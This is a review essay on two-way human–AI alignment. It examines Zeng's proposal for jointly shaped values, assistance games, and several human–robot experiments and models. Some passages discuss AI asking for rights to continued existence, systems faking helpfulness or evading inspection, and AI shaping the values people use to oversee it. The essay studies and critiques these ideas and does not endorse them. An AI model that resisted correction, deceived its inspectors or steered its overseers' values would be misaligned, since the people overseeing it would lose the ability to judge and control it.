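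Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, model shared feeling. Their agent shows outward signs when it is in distress, and its network learns to connect the feeling with the signs. Seeing the same signs in another agent then triggers distress in the first agent, which lowers a simulated dopamine signal and gives it a reason to help.

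The researchers tried the model in a two-agent rescue task, with robots, and in a snowdrift game, where everyone gains if somebody clears the road but each player would rather someone else did it. Agents with more empathy were more willing to interrupt their own tasks to help, and their partners' empathy also affected how they behaved. Zhao and colleagues warn that human empathy tends to favour relatives and one's own group, so an AI with the same bias might empathise most with other AIs.

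Neither project tested any change in human values, and the trapped figure in the vat experiment doesn't move. The results are early evidence that designers can make a machine put another's welfare ahead of its task, but they don't show whether people should revise their values for a machine's sake.

A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Psychology predicts a "Human–AI Empathy Loop", in which people who receive empathy from an AI become more likely to respond with empathy of their own (Gu, 2025). If so, a company could win its users' concern for a machine by making it sound caring, whether or not the machine has any feelings.

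### The argument for new values

Zeng and colleagues' case for changing human values has four steps:

1. AGI and superintelligence will not keep to conventional human values.
2. They will ask for rights of their own, such as privacy, dignity and continued existence.
3. Alignment that humans impose from one side cannot last.
4. Humans and AI must therefore shape new values together.

Zeng and colleagues support the first step by saying that such systems would be able and willing to improve on a human-centred value system. But a system could be able to do this without being willing to. A robot whose only reward is the human's reward would judge any change to its goal by that same reward, and would usually have reason to refuse. Real systems may not match this design, and Carey's example of a sign error shows that even a small departure from it can have very bad results.

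Xia (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar first step through a different argument. He claims that a machine can't tell which facts matter in daily life unless it has needs, and that it won't have needs without a vulnerable body. Such a machine would develop values of its own. But language models have picked up a good deal of common sense without bodies, so builders may not need to give machines vulnerable bodies.

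Whether the first step is true depends on what people build. In an interview before a November 2025 lecture, reported in Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, Zeng said that AI could become a tool, a partner or an adversary, depending above all on how people construct it today. His own plan gives AI a self, emotions and a reason to preserve its existence, which makes the first step more likely to be true. Someone who works on assistance games can reply that it is safest not to build such a machine.

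The second step is a prediction about what AI will say. Requests for dignity are poor evidence of interests on their own, because a system trained on human writing could make them without having any interests. A system that does have interests might also never ask.

The better argument here is that if an AI has interests of its own, people may owe it something regardless of requests or benefit to humans, just as they owe something to animals that can neither bargain nor retaliate. *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* draws on this argument when it says society should include artificial animals and plants because they are alive as well as useful. An assistance game can't represent this obligation. Its only reward is the human's, so harm to the robot matters only if the human cares about it.

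This is the strongest reason in Zeng's work for changing how people treat AI, but it depends on a fact that the principles assume. They define AGI as living and include no test for telling a system that has interests from one that only behaves as if it does. Accepting this reason may also require less change in values than it seems to. Suppose Alice already thinks it wrong to read another person's diary. If she became convinced that her assistant had a private life that mattered to it, she could apply the same standard to the assistant. She would have changed her belief about the assistant but not her values. Someone who thinks that only humans can ever matter would need to change their values too.

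Zeng and colleagues give two reasons for the third step. The moral one is that imposed values leave no room for a superintelligence's autonomy, which is a fault only if that autonomy deserves respect. The practical one is that people can't reliably supervise a system they no longer understand. This is a serious problem for every approach that relies on human judgment, including assistance games, but it is only a reason to think that control may fail. Jointly shaped values could also fail if the stronger party later decides to revise them again.

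The fourth step therefore needs some reason to think that a superintelligence would keep its side of the arrangement. Zeng's own comparison makes that harder to believe. In the Yenching lecture, he said that humans might be to a superintelligence what ants are to humans. He added that when people ask a chatbot about ants and humans, it usually lists ways to use ants, such as in medicine or animal feed. Few builders would move a road to spare ants, even if the ants had changed their values to suit us.

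Zeng replies that AI will learn from our example, so the way humans treat weaker beings now will shape how a superintelligence treats humans later. That gives people a reason to be kinder to ants, and to AI, before AI has bargaining power over humans. This is plausible for systems that learn from human behaviour, but the group offers no experiment to show that a very capable system would be more likely to copy our kindness than our habit of eating whatever is useful to us.

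Zeng and his co-authors write in their 2025 paper that nothing would guarantee harmony, and that joint values would only give AI good reasons for it. Failure on either side would ruin the arrangement. Zeng has also become more cautious about AI's goodwill. The 2023 principles suggest that a more intelligent being would probably also have more empathy and altruism, so humans who adjust their place in the world can be confident. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he asks what happens if superintelligence turns out to be "super-malevolent" instead.

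### Who has the final say?

The 2025 paper calls for a "human-centered ultimate decision" and also for values that humans and AI shape together. But humans keep the final decision only if they can reject whatever the AI proposes, in which case the AI is only an adviser.

The two demands might apply at different times. Zeng and colleagues want humans to use oversight to instil good character while AI is still controllable, and they reserve joint design for AGI and superintelligence. On this reading, though, people would start to share the final decision just as mistakes became most dangerous. Zeng and colleagues don't say who would decide when to start sharing it.

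They might also apply to different subjects, with humans keeping the last word on safety and negotiating over everything else. Under the privacy principle, for example, an AI's privacy gives way when human safety is really at risk. Much would then depend on who judges the risk. The principles require an AI to explain itself when its private affairs concern humans, but this helps only if humans can check the explanation.

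A third possibility is that humans keep every formal power but come to want different things. They would still make the final decision, using values that the AI had helped to form. This would satisfy the wording of both demands, but that decision would be a much weaker safeguard because the AI would have influenced the standard people use to judge it.

Representing the human side is also difficult. Xia points out that people in the same society and period hold conflicting moral views, so there is no single set of human values to represent. Under Zeng's principles, digital humans also count as essentially human. If someone could copy a digital mind a million times, it would matter a great deal whether each copy had a vote.

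### When coexistence lasts

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) examine the third step with a mathematical model from MIT. They treat AI systems that share the same software as a lineage, which grows as people or the systems make more copies. Each copy either spends some of its resources on helping humans or uses them all to replicate itself. Lineages that reproduce faster become more common. The model involves no negotiation over values and doesn't require the AI to have motives.

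Helping humans is costly, so it survives only if it brings a lineage some advantage over its rivals. In the model this comes from disasters, such as a fault in shared software that disables every copy at once. If people prefer to restore the systems that have helped them, helping works as insurance. When restoration is the only thing people offer, the share of helpful activity that selection favours is

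p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative and one if it is above one. Here p is the chance of a disaster in each cycle of training and deployment, and c is the fraction of its normal growth that a copy gives up by helping. Humans judge correctly which copies have helped with probability s, which must be above one-half. The last quantity, h, is the AI's capacity to restore itself divided by the humans' capacity to restore it.

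Suppose disasters come in 2 per cent of cycles and helping reduces growth by 10 per cent. If people judge perfectly and the AI can't restore itself at all, 20 per cent of its activity will be helpful. If people judge correctly 90 per cent of the time, that share falls to about 8 per cent, and below about 86 per cent accuracy it falls to zero. Even with perfect judgment, it reaches zero once the AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

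Humans may die out even if AI gives them some help. Suppose helpful activity benefits the human population exactly as much as self-directed activity harms it, and AI's influence grows without limit as AI becomes more common. At least half of AI's activity must then be helpful for humans to survive. If selection favours only 20 per cent helpful activity, and AI can outgrow humans without their help, the human population shrinks towards zero. The timing of disasters can also matter. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations of a version in which a larger human population is better at restoring AI. All the runs had the same starting point and differed only in when disasters struck. In 52 per cent of them, humans got onto the path of lasting growth within ten generations.

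The model partly supports Zeng's claim that imposed alignment can't last. People can penalise unhelpful systems by restricting how much they replicate, but if the penalties are too harsh and inspectors make mistakes, systems that fake helpfulness or escape inspection do better than honest ones. In one example, where inspectors misjudge one system in ten, honestly helpful systems do best only if the penalty cuts replication by between about 12 and 56 per cent. Once controls end, the helpfulness they produced can disappear quickly. Suppose helping reduces a system's replication by 5 per cent per cycle, people support all AI equally, and AI goes through 50 cycles in a human generation. Over that generation, the size of a fully helpful lineage relative to a selfish one falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value.

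But the model's remedy differs from Zeng's because it requires humans to keep telling helpful AI from unhelpful AI and favouring the helpful kind. If humans restored every AI out of respect for life, helping them would bring no advantage, and selection would eliminate that behaviour. Zeng's principles do withdraw protection from AI that breaks the law or threatens human existence, but a system could avoid both and still do nothing for people. Respect for AI autonomy raises a similar problem, because in the model help disappears when AI no longer needs human support.

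Zeng could correctly object that the model leaves out the inner morality he is counting on, since Lo and Zhao represent what AI does and not what it cares about. But an AI that helps out of real empathy still uses resources that a selfish competitor keeps. To survive, it would need rewards that make up for this loss, or rules that every developer followed.

Checking which systems deserve support takes effort, and everyone may benefit from it, including those who never check. When everyone benefits equally, selection removes the people who check. The model leaves room for one change in human character here, since a society that valued checking for its own sake might do better, but this is a different change from learning to respect AI.

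Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Nobody knows the real values of p, c or s, and the model's humans and machines pass on fixed types of behaviour instead of thinking about what to do.

### Gongsheng, or becoming together

The Chinese word *gongsheng* translates the biological term "symbiosis" but is also used more widely in philosophy and politics. Song and Zhan, in *Gongsheng Across Contexts* (2024), present it as a philosophy of "co-becoming". Bing Song directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, a research organisation. Noema's *The Philosophy Of Co-Becoming* reports her view that living things can only live together, not as self-contained individuals, and that each one's flourishing depends on the others'.

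This challenges the assumption in assistance games that a human starts with a fixed θ, which the robot has to discover. If people always become who they are through their relations with others, then an AI that changes someone's values is doing what parents, friends and cities have always done. It also makes the do-nothing baseline look less neutral. Without an assistant, Alice would still have been shaped by other people, and the values she would have had don't deserve special authority just because no AI was involved.

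Accepting symbiosis doesn't mean welcoming every influence. Biologists also use "symbiosis" for parasites and their hosts, so a symbiotic relationship can be bad for one side. Gongsheng is attractive because both sides flourish, but someone still has to judge whether they do. If the relationship has already changed that person's standards, judging this is no easier than it was in an assistance game.

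Song's own proposal for AI is also more modest than Zeng's. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Human Relations*, she would treat AI systems as "companions" within a human ethical order. That order could require people to treat machines more considerately even if the machines didn't help write its rules. Although their positions differ, Zeng contributed a chapter to an earlier book on AI and Chinese philosophy that Song edited.

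Chinese philosophers disagree about how much there is to fear from AI. Song's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* draws on Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism to explain why some of them are less alarmed than their Western counterparts. According to a Berggruen Institute press release about the earlier book, Song has also observed that many of them worry deeply about the loss of human autonomy.

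### Keeping control and slowing down

Some Chinese advocates of symbiosis also want humans to control AI. Xia, for example, wants to keep machines dependent on people. He would have them live in different places, with machines preferring deserts and humans preferring sunny plains. They would also do different work. Machines would do dangerous or physical jobs, while people wrote poetry and philosophy and kept producing the electricity that machines need. He also thinks no machine should control the production of every resource or have more general abilities than people do.

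This fits Lo and Zhao's finding that help lasts longer when AI depends on human support. Such dependence is hard to combine with superintelligence as Zeng defines it, since a system that surpasses people in every ability would not need them to run the power stations. Xia asks people to recognise machines' values as worthwhile in themselves, but they need not adopt those values or merge them with their own. He expects many human and machine communities to keep different values and learn to understand one another. He also admits that his proposal could lead to new dangers, including the decline of human abilities and the replacement of people by machines.

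Zeng would restrict what humans do with AI as well as what AI does to humans. In his slides on AI safety, he lists giving up "meaningful and sufficient" human control as a red line, but he also asks whether human control could itself bring catastrophe, with military use of AI as his example.

In the February 2026 interview, Zeng called for slower work on superintelligence. He told a *People's Daily* commentator that safety must come first, even if that makes a system somewhat less capable, and that current training from human feedback would probably not work on a superintelligence. *China Daily* also reports that he called for an effective international body to coordinate AI governance. He said that making the first superintelligence safe for everyone would require countries to cooperate, even though creating it might not.

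Delaying superintelligence fits the rest of Zeng's programme. His slides say that an AI able to evolve by itself would adapt easily, while human minds change much more slowly. He expects that getting humans to align with the future will be harder than aligning AI with humans. If people must revise their values before they can live safely with superintelligence, its developers would have to wait for them to do so.

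## What does Western work on two-way alignment ask humans to change?

Zeng wants people to be ready to revise their values. Most Western researchers who write about two-way alignment want people only to learn new skills, understand AI better or settle on conventions with it. In their experiments the human's goal stays fixed, even when the researchers call the result value alignment in both directions.

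### Learning to use, question and check AI

Shen and colleagues have done the most to define the field. For their 2024 review, they selected 411 papers from more than 34,000 and sorted them into two directions of alignment. Aligning AI to humans means finding out what people value and building it into a system by training the system, steering it or letting users customise it. Assistance games would belong in this category. Aligning humans to AI means helping people and societies adapt their thinking and behaviour to AI.

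The second direction includes courses in AI literacy, explanations of a system's decisions, research on when people should rely on its advice, and audits of systems already in use. It also includes people learning to write better prompts, hand over parts of a task, or practise programming and public speaking with an AI tutor. Shen and colleagues add research on AI's effects on jobs, privacy and relationships, along with the laws societies pass in response.

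"Aligning humans to AI" is an odd name for some of this, because people adapt to the AI in order to hold it to standards they already have. An auditor has to learn how a company's hiring software works to discover that it marks down women, but her idea of fairness stays the same, as does a doctor's idea of good care when she learns when to ignore a diagnostic program. *Intent-driven embodied artificial intelligence*, a paper on robots that act on people's intentions, describes two-way alignment in similar terms. The robot conforms to human preferences and social norms, and people become able to interpret, audit and correct it.

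Shen and colleagues mostly propose that people learn how AI works, but some of their proposals are closer to learning to teach it. They call for interfaces that draw out people's values in conversation, because people often struggle to put those values into a prompt.

In the review, Shen and colleagues discuss changes in values mainly as something for AI developers to deal with. They expect AI to influence what people value, so they want developers to keep updating their systems and to try to forecast how human values will evolve. On the human side, they ask researchers to keep examining AI's effects on values, skills and relationships, but they don't ask anyone to adopt a new value.

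They offer little evidence that AI already changes people's values. They cite an experiment in which writing with an AI assistant changed how people saw their writing, how they went about it and how well they did, but all of these could change without altering a person's idea of good writing.

Forecasting values is also risky because the forecast can cause the change it predicts. Suppose Alice's assistant predicts that she will care less about her health next year, so it starts suggesting more burgers now. She gets used to them, and the prediction comes true. To avoid this, the assistant would have to predict what Alice would come to value without its suggestions, which is the do-nothing baseline again.

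In the latest version of the review, *Position*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should define alignment as a relationship that runs both ways and changes over time. They describe the human side as cognitive, behavioural and societal adaptation, still without listing values. They also report large gaps in research on long-term interaction, where one would expect changes in values to appear. In a companion piece for a conference on human–computer interaction, *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), they again criticise most alignment research as static and centred on the AI.

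Other reviewers treat changing values mainly as a danger. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) review 172 papers and define value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and machines. They accept that autonomous systems may shape how human values develop, and they found that one worry drawing researchers to the field is that interacting with such systems will damage those values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) is an exception, as its main subject is how to govern preference change.

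### Learning what the robots believe

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment that sounds closest to mutual value change, though it is only partly Western because the group had members in Beijing as well as at the University of California, Los Angeles. People played a game in which a commander and three robot scouts look for a safe route across a 20 × 20 map. Only the scouts can see and move around the terrain, and only the commander knows how much each of four goals matters: saving time, investigating possible bombs, exploring the map and collecting gold.

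The experimenters gave each participant the weights for these goals as percentages. For some participants one goal mattered far more than the rest, for others two goals mattered equally, and for a few every goal mattered except gold. The scouts started with each goal at 25 per cent.

In each round, every scout proposes a path and the commander accepts or rejects it, so three proposals allow eight possible replies. The scouts assume that the paths she accepts fit her weights better than the ones she rejects, and that she is trying to teach them. Under the second assumption, the probability of a reply is proportional to exp(−βd²), where d is the distance between her true weights and the estimate the scouts would reach after that reply, and β is again her reliability. The scouts can therefore learn something from the seven replies she didn't give.

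Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) had already built this kind of reasoning into assistance games in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*. Yuan and colleagues added communication from the AI to the human, with scouts that explain their decisions.

The researchers tested how much the explanations helped. One group of participants saw only the proposed paths. A second group also saw a one-sentence reason, for example that a path was among the best 1 per cent for saving time. A third group saw all of this, plus the costs of each path and how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing. Of the 167 students who passed a test on the rules, they removed 19 for failing attention checks and 13 as statistical outliers, which left 135, with 45 in each group.

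The researchers used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the scouts' ranking of the goals matched the true ranking. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated rankings. τ was 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Four goals make six pairs, so without ties, a τ of 0.5 means that the scouts ordered 4.5 pairs correctly on average, compared with three by guessing. The difference between the explanation groups and the proposals-only group appeared within the first quarter of the game. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.

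Every second round, the participants also estimated which weights the scouts were using. Those who saw only proposals did not improve at this. Both explanation groups did, and the group with full explanations did best. So watching a robot act may not be enough to learn its goals, even over about fifteen rounds of giving it feedback.

Full explanations also made the games longer, at 32 minutes on average against about 22 with brief ones, and the scouts learned little or nothing more. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have had too much to take in, or that eight possible replies gave them no way to use what they had understood. The three groups trusted the scouts about equally, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination. The researchers left it to later work to test whether better alignment improves team performance.

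In this experiment, "bidirectional value alignment" means that the scouts learn the commander's weights while she learns their current estimate of those weights. The weights are fixed and stay on her screen throughout the game. In effect, it is an assistance game in which the robots show the human what they have inferred.

The result is good evidence that an AI learns more from people who understand it. But the participants were acting on weights that someone else had chosen, so the experiment can't show how explanations affect a person's own priorities. If a scout keeps telling an undecided commander how much time a path would save, the commander may begin to care more about time, which would have counted as a mistake in Yuan's game.

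*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat et al., 2023) reports two experiments with 54 participants in total. Each participant searched a town for gunmen with the help of a robotic adviser. At every building, the adviser recommended either sending in an armoured robot first, which took about 15 seconds, or going straight in, which meant losing 5 points of health if a gunman was there. Participants decided for themselves how to weigh health against time. One version of the adviser learned and adopted each participant's weighting, while the other versions kept their own.

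When the adviser began with a good estimate of what people generally want, adopting each person's balance improved neither trust nor performance. When it began without one, adopting the person's balance raised trust and made people think the team was doing better, although measured performance stayed the same. Only the adviser was expected to adapt. Its learning method also assumed that each person's balance stayed the same throughout the mission. If the advice was slowly making someone more cautious, the adviser would have treated that added caution as a preference the person had held all along.

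### Agreeing on how to do a task

Well before the phrase "two-way alignment" became common, roboticists were studying how humans and robots adapt to each other. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines co-adaptation, without mentioning values, as a process in which partners change their behaviour, mental models or both while working together.

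Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, give the clearest model of how this works. Suppose a woman and a robot are turning a table to carry it out of a room. She starts turning it anticlockwise, not knowing that the robot has calculated that clockwise is better. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) gives the rule the robot uses to predict what she will do. Whenever the two disagree, she switches to the robot's way at the next step with probability α, which the researchers call her adaptability. She judges the robot's behaviour only from its last few moves, because people don't keep a whole history in mind.

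If α is 0.5, the chance that she will have switched after three disagreements is 87.5 per cent. If α is 0.1, the chance is only 27 per cent. The robot can't see α, but it can learn about it by insisting for a while. Suppose it starts out thinking 0.5 and 0.1 are equally likely. If she holds out three times, it should put the chance that α is 0.1 at about 85 per cent. It then does better to give in and turn the table her way, which also keeps her trust.

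In experiments with people, a robot that planned this way made teams more effective than one that only adapted to its partner. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of such studies, reports that the 2016 version of the work had 69 participants and measured effectiveness, performance and trust.

The human gives up her habitual way of turning the table but keeps her goal of getting it out of the room, and she might be grateful afterwards. But the robot estimates how readily she gives way and then decides whether to press her to change, and the same planning would work if a designer modelled her values instead of her way of turning a table. Pressing her is acceptable here because there is a better way to move the table and she can check the result by her own standard.

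### BiCA and its limits on drift

Li and Song (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University make a bolder case for human adaptation in *Co-Alignment*. They object that RLHF treats human thinking as fixed and assumes people's preferences are stable and close to the best available. They compare a good human–AI team to a chess grandmaster working with a computer. The grandmaster plays best by learning from the machine rather than copying its moves. Their method, Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA), trains both partners together.

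The main test is a navigation task on an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles on 20–30% of the squares. The AI moves through the grid but sees only the 3 × 3 area around it. Its partner sees the whole map and can send short messages such as a compass direction or a number. The pair has 80 steps to reach the goal, which earns 50 points, and loses 1 point for every step, 5 for every collision and a small amount for every word.

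As they practise, both partners change how they act and what their messages mean. BiCA limits how far each can drift from its starting policy. It measures drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If D is a partner's drift and τ here is the amount allowed, the partner pays a penalty of

λ × max(0, D − τ).

Training raises λ as long as the partner is over its limit and lowers it again once it is back within it.

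For example, suppose the partner with the map at first sends "north" nine times out of ten in some situation and "east" otherwise. The drift is about 0.04 if practice changes this split to eight and two, and about 0.51 if practice changes it to five and five. With an allowance of 0.2, the first change incurs no penalty and the second incurs a penalty of about 0.31λ.

Pairs trained with BiCA reached the goal in 85.5 per cent of attempts, against 70.3 per cent for pairs in which only the AI adapted. They also needed fewer steps on average, 53.8 against 59.7. Li and Song add that BiCA was 23 per cent more robust under conditions the pairs hadn't met in training.

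But the "human" in this task was a second neural network, which the researchers programmed to garble some of its messages and to update its code only occasionally. The result shows that two networks trained to work together can do better than one network adapting to a partner that doesn't learn. People don't learn the way networks do, and they may tire of keeping up with a code that changes.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of human adaptation. The one-way pairs lacked the component that invents a shared code, the component that translates between the two networks' internal representations, and an instructor network that gives occasional hints. Any of these could account for part of the 15-point difference. The instructor matters especially for the robustness result, because the experiment made the simulated human's messages noisier in unfamiliar conditions when there was no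 instructor. BiCA's large lead in "mutual adaptation", 89.6 per cent against 27.2, is even weaker evidence of that effect, since the other pairs included a partner that couldn't adapt.

Li and Song also tested variants to see which settings mattered. On average, the groups of variants reached the goal in only 7.5 to 9.9 per cent of attempts, and the best single variant reached it in 15.6 per cent. These rates are far below both figures in the main comparison, and the main text gives no reason for this. Until someone explains the gap, there is reason to be cautious about the 85.5 per cent figure, even as a result about networks.

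The limits on drift are still interesting as an attempt to define how much an AI may change its partner, but they would be hard to apply to a person. Developers can penalise a network for drifting, but with a person they could only restrict the AI and then watch what the person does. BiCA also measures drift from where the partner started, rather than from where the partner would be if the AI had done nothing. If Alice grows more adventurous about food over ten years for reasons of her own, a BiCA-style limit would count that as drift and work against it.

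Limiting how much a person's policy can change doesn't limit how much her values can change either. Someone who learns a new set of signals can far exceed the limit while still wanting the same things. Another person's values could change a great deal without affecting the few messages that the system records. Li and Song criticise RLHF for assuming stable preferences, but they test their alternative on a navigation task in which both partners keep the same scoring rule, and so the same preferences, throughout.

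They admit most of these limits, including the simulated partner and the short episodes, and write that society needs a wider discussion of how far AI should shape human thinking.

### AI as part of the self

All of these researchers treat the human and the AI as two separate parties. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), based in Almaty and London, argue in *Position* that this view is becoming mistaken because AI is turning into a working part of people's own minds. AI influences what someone notices and which options she considers before she starts to deliberate, so it may already have shaped the standard she uses to review its suggestions. They conclude that safety has to come from how the human–AI pair regulates itself, and that tighter outside control of the AI won't be enough.

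The argument draws on an old idea in philosophy of mind, that a notebook or a calculator can be part of how a person thinks. Gutoreva and colleagues believe that AI goes further than earlier tools because it also weighs evidence and recommends conclusions. They expect that users will absorb preferences and ways of reasoning that an AI produced and come to regard them as their own.

They welcome this only under certain conditions. They want a partnership in which people still set goals and make the decisions that depend on values, while AI finds patterns, combines information and explores what might have happened otherwise. They warn that people who hand over their judgment without any structure may lose the ability to take it back. To prevent this, they would require an AI to justify its claims, signal its uncertainty and draw on a range of sources. So they ask people to change their habits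 of thought and their idea of the boundary between themselves and the machine.

This claim is stronger than Shen's or Yuan's, and it has the same weakness as Zeng's reliance on a final human decision, because people may decide using values the AI gave them. Gutoreva and colleagues need a way to tell whether Alice has accepted a suggestion for good reasons or merely stopped resisting.

The paper suggests measuring how closely a person and an AI are coupled by the mutual information between their decisions, meaning how much one party's decisions reveal about the other's. This measure can't show which one has adapted to the other, because mutual information is the same in both directions. It would be equally high if an assistant had learned Alice's tastes perfectly or if Alice had given up her tastes and followed the assistant. The paper also suggests measuring how far people's conclusions depart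 from the AI's advice in comparable situations. This is more useful, although people can also follow advice because it is good. The paper argues for a position and reports no experiment of its own that would settle how far this merging has gone.

### What moves on each side

Zeng's proposal differs from the others more in what should adapt than in how much. The experiments can't show that human values stay fixed when people work with AI, because Yuan's group assigned the values, Li and Song simulated the human, and the others measured performance and trust.

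| Work | What changes in the AI | What changes in the human | What happens to human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games, including the version by Fisac and colleagues | Its belief about θ, and so what it does | Her policy, as she learns to teach | They stay fixed |
| Shen and colleagues | Its training and behaviour, with regular updates | Skills, understanding, trust, habits and laws | They probably change, and developers must keep up |
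| Yuan and colleagues | Its estimate of the user's weights | Her picture of what the robots believe | The experimenters assign them and they stay fixed |
| Bhat and Shi | Its estimate of the user's priorities and, in one version, its own goal | Her trust in the adviser | They are her own, and the model assumes they stay fixed |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues | Its estimate of her adaptability, and its way of doing the task | Her way of doing the task | The model leaves them out |
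| Li and Song | Its policy and code, within a drift limit | A simulated human's policy and code, within a drift limit | Both partners keep one scoring rule |
| Gutoreva and colleagues | Its role, from outside tool to part of a person's thinking | Habits of thought and sense of self | People decide on them but may absorb the AI's preferences |
| Zeng's super co-alignment | It gains a sense of self, empathy and a conscience, and helps to shape shared values | Attitudes to AI, laws and eventually values | They are supposed to change, together with the AI's |

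## What is gained by letting human values change?

The experiments on two-way alignment kept people's goals fixed, so the case for letting values change rests on ordinary experience and a few formal models of what happens when a machine holds people to their past preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several ways preferences can change. Alice might learn that heavy dinners ruin her sleep and begin to prefer light ones. She might think about how farmers treat pigs and give up pork. She might eat bitter vegetables every week until she likes them, as people practise an art to appreciate it better. Her tastes might simply drift. They might also adapt to what is available, so that if the only shop nearby sells fried chicken, she stops wanting anything else.

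People welcome many such changes, and they value teachers and therapists partly for bringing them about. *Constructive Alignment* points out that some institutions exist to change what people value. Schools try to make children fair and tolerant, following Aristotle's view that moral education trains desire through habit. Public health services try to make people want fewer cigarettes. An assistant that took Alice's θ as fixed would work against this kind of change, because it would keep giving her what she used to like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences also change people in ways they can't foresee. An assistant guided only by people's present values could steer them away from such experiences.

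The case for letting values change is strongest when bad conditions produced people's current preferences. A woman whose family never let her study may sincerely say that she doesn't want to. An assistant that fully satisfies this preference helps keep her from getting an education.

### Learning what one wants and coming to want something else

Assistance games can handle some of these changes. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) drop the assumption that the human knows θ from the start. In their model, a person repeatedly chooses among options. Each option has a fixed average value to her, but she doesn't know what it is. In each round she asks for one option, the robot supplies that one or another, and she finds out how much she likes it. The robot sees only what she asks for. Their example is someone trying out ways to arrange her desk.

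Suppose Alice knows how much she likes salad and tries lentil stew for the first time. The cook burns it, so she goes back to salad and never orders stew again, although on average she would enjoy it more. A robot that assumes she knows her own tastes will serve the dish she requests most, which is salad. Chan and colleagues prove that a human and robot like this can keep settling on the worse dish forever. A robot that models her as still learning can serve the stew again at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise give her what she requests most. As long as she most often requests the dish that has been best so far, the share of dinners that are not her true favourite approaches zero over time.

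A person can be easy to help even if she learns poorly. Suppose one dish satisfies Alice 80 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. She reorders a dish after a good dinner and switches after a bad one. Alone, she would eat the worse dish on a quarter of evenings for as long as she followed this rule. But each order shows whether she liked the previous dinner, so a robot that knows her rule can do as well as if it had seen all her ratings.

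In these cases, Alice had a fixed answer to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an extension in which the AI aims at what a person would want if she were better informed or had thought harder. They consider this only a partial solution, because some changes in preferences don't come from better information. If Alice has a child, she may come to care about eating together more than about health or pleasure. Her old preferences weren't mistaken, and her new ones are no better informed. An assistance game scores the robot by a single θ, but Alice's preferences before and after the change correspond to different values of θ.

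A defender of fixed targets could let θ stand for a rule that gives Alice's preferences in every circumstance, ranking health and pleasure highest before the child arrives and company highest afterwards. The robot would then learn the change in her preferences as part of the rule. This works unless the robot's actions affect which circumstances arise. In that case, the rule doesn't determine which version of Alice the robot should bring about, because each version would judge the result by her own standard.

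In practice, a change of values is hard to tell from noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 participants, who each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks and saw some pairs of patients repeatedly. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to settle on a simpler rule that used fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. An AI that adapted to every change would also be adapting to the effects of tiredness and inattention. Two weeks is also too short to show much about how values develop over a lifetime.

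Under the rubric in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, an AI hasn't distorted someone's values if it helped her put into words what she already valued or corrected a fact her view depended on, both of which are cases of learning. The rubric also allows a real change of position if she has thought it through and feels the new view is her own.

### When an assistant pulls people towards their past

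Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what a fixed or outdated target could cost a whole society. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, represent a person's values as a point V. Her assistant keeps a record of them, M. A third point, E, stands for the values that would serve her best in present conditions, and it moves as those conditions change. For example, E might move towards thrift when jobs become less secure. For one person and one assistant, the equations are

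dV/dt = α(M − V) + w_learn(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M).

In the first equation, the assistant pulls her values towards its record with strength α, while experience pulls them towards E with strength w_learn. In the second, the assistant updates its record at rate λ.

If E moves at a steady speed v, the person's values end up moving at the same speed but a fixed distance behind. That lag is

(α + λ)/(λ · w_learn) × v.

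The formula follows from two steps. First, the record can keep pace with her only if it trails her by v/λ, so the assistant pulls her back with force αv/λ. Second, experience has to overcome this pull and also move her forward at speed v, and experience pulls harder the further she is from E.

The table uses the simulations' default settings, w_learn = 0.05 and v = 0.002. The last column is the model's measure of how well her values serve her, exp(−2 × lag²), which equals 1 when they fit perfectly.

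| Setting | Record's distance behind the user | User's lag behind E | How well her values serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI influence (α = 0, λ = 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.997 |
| Default influence (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.987 |
| Default influence, faster updates (α = 0.1, λ = 0.5) | 0.004 | 0.048 | 0.995 |
| Strong influence (α = 0.5, λ = 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.891 |

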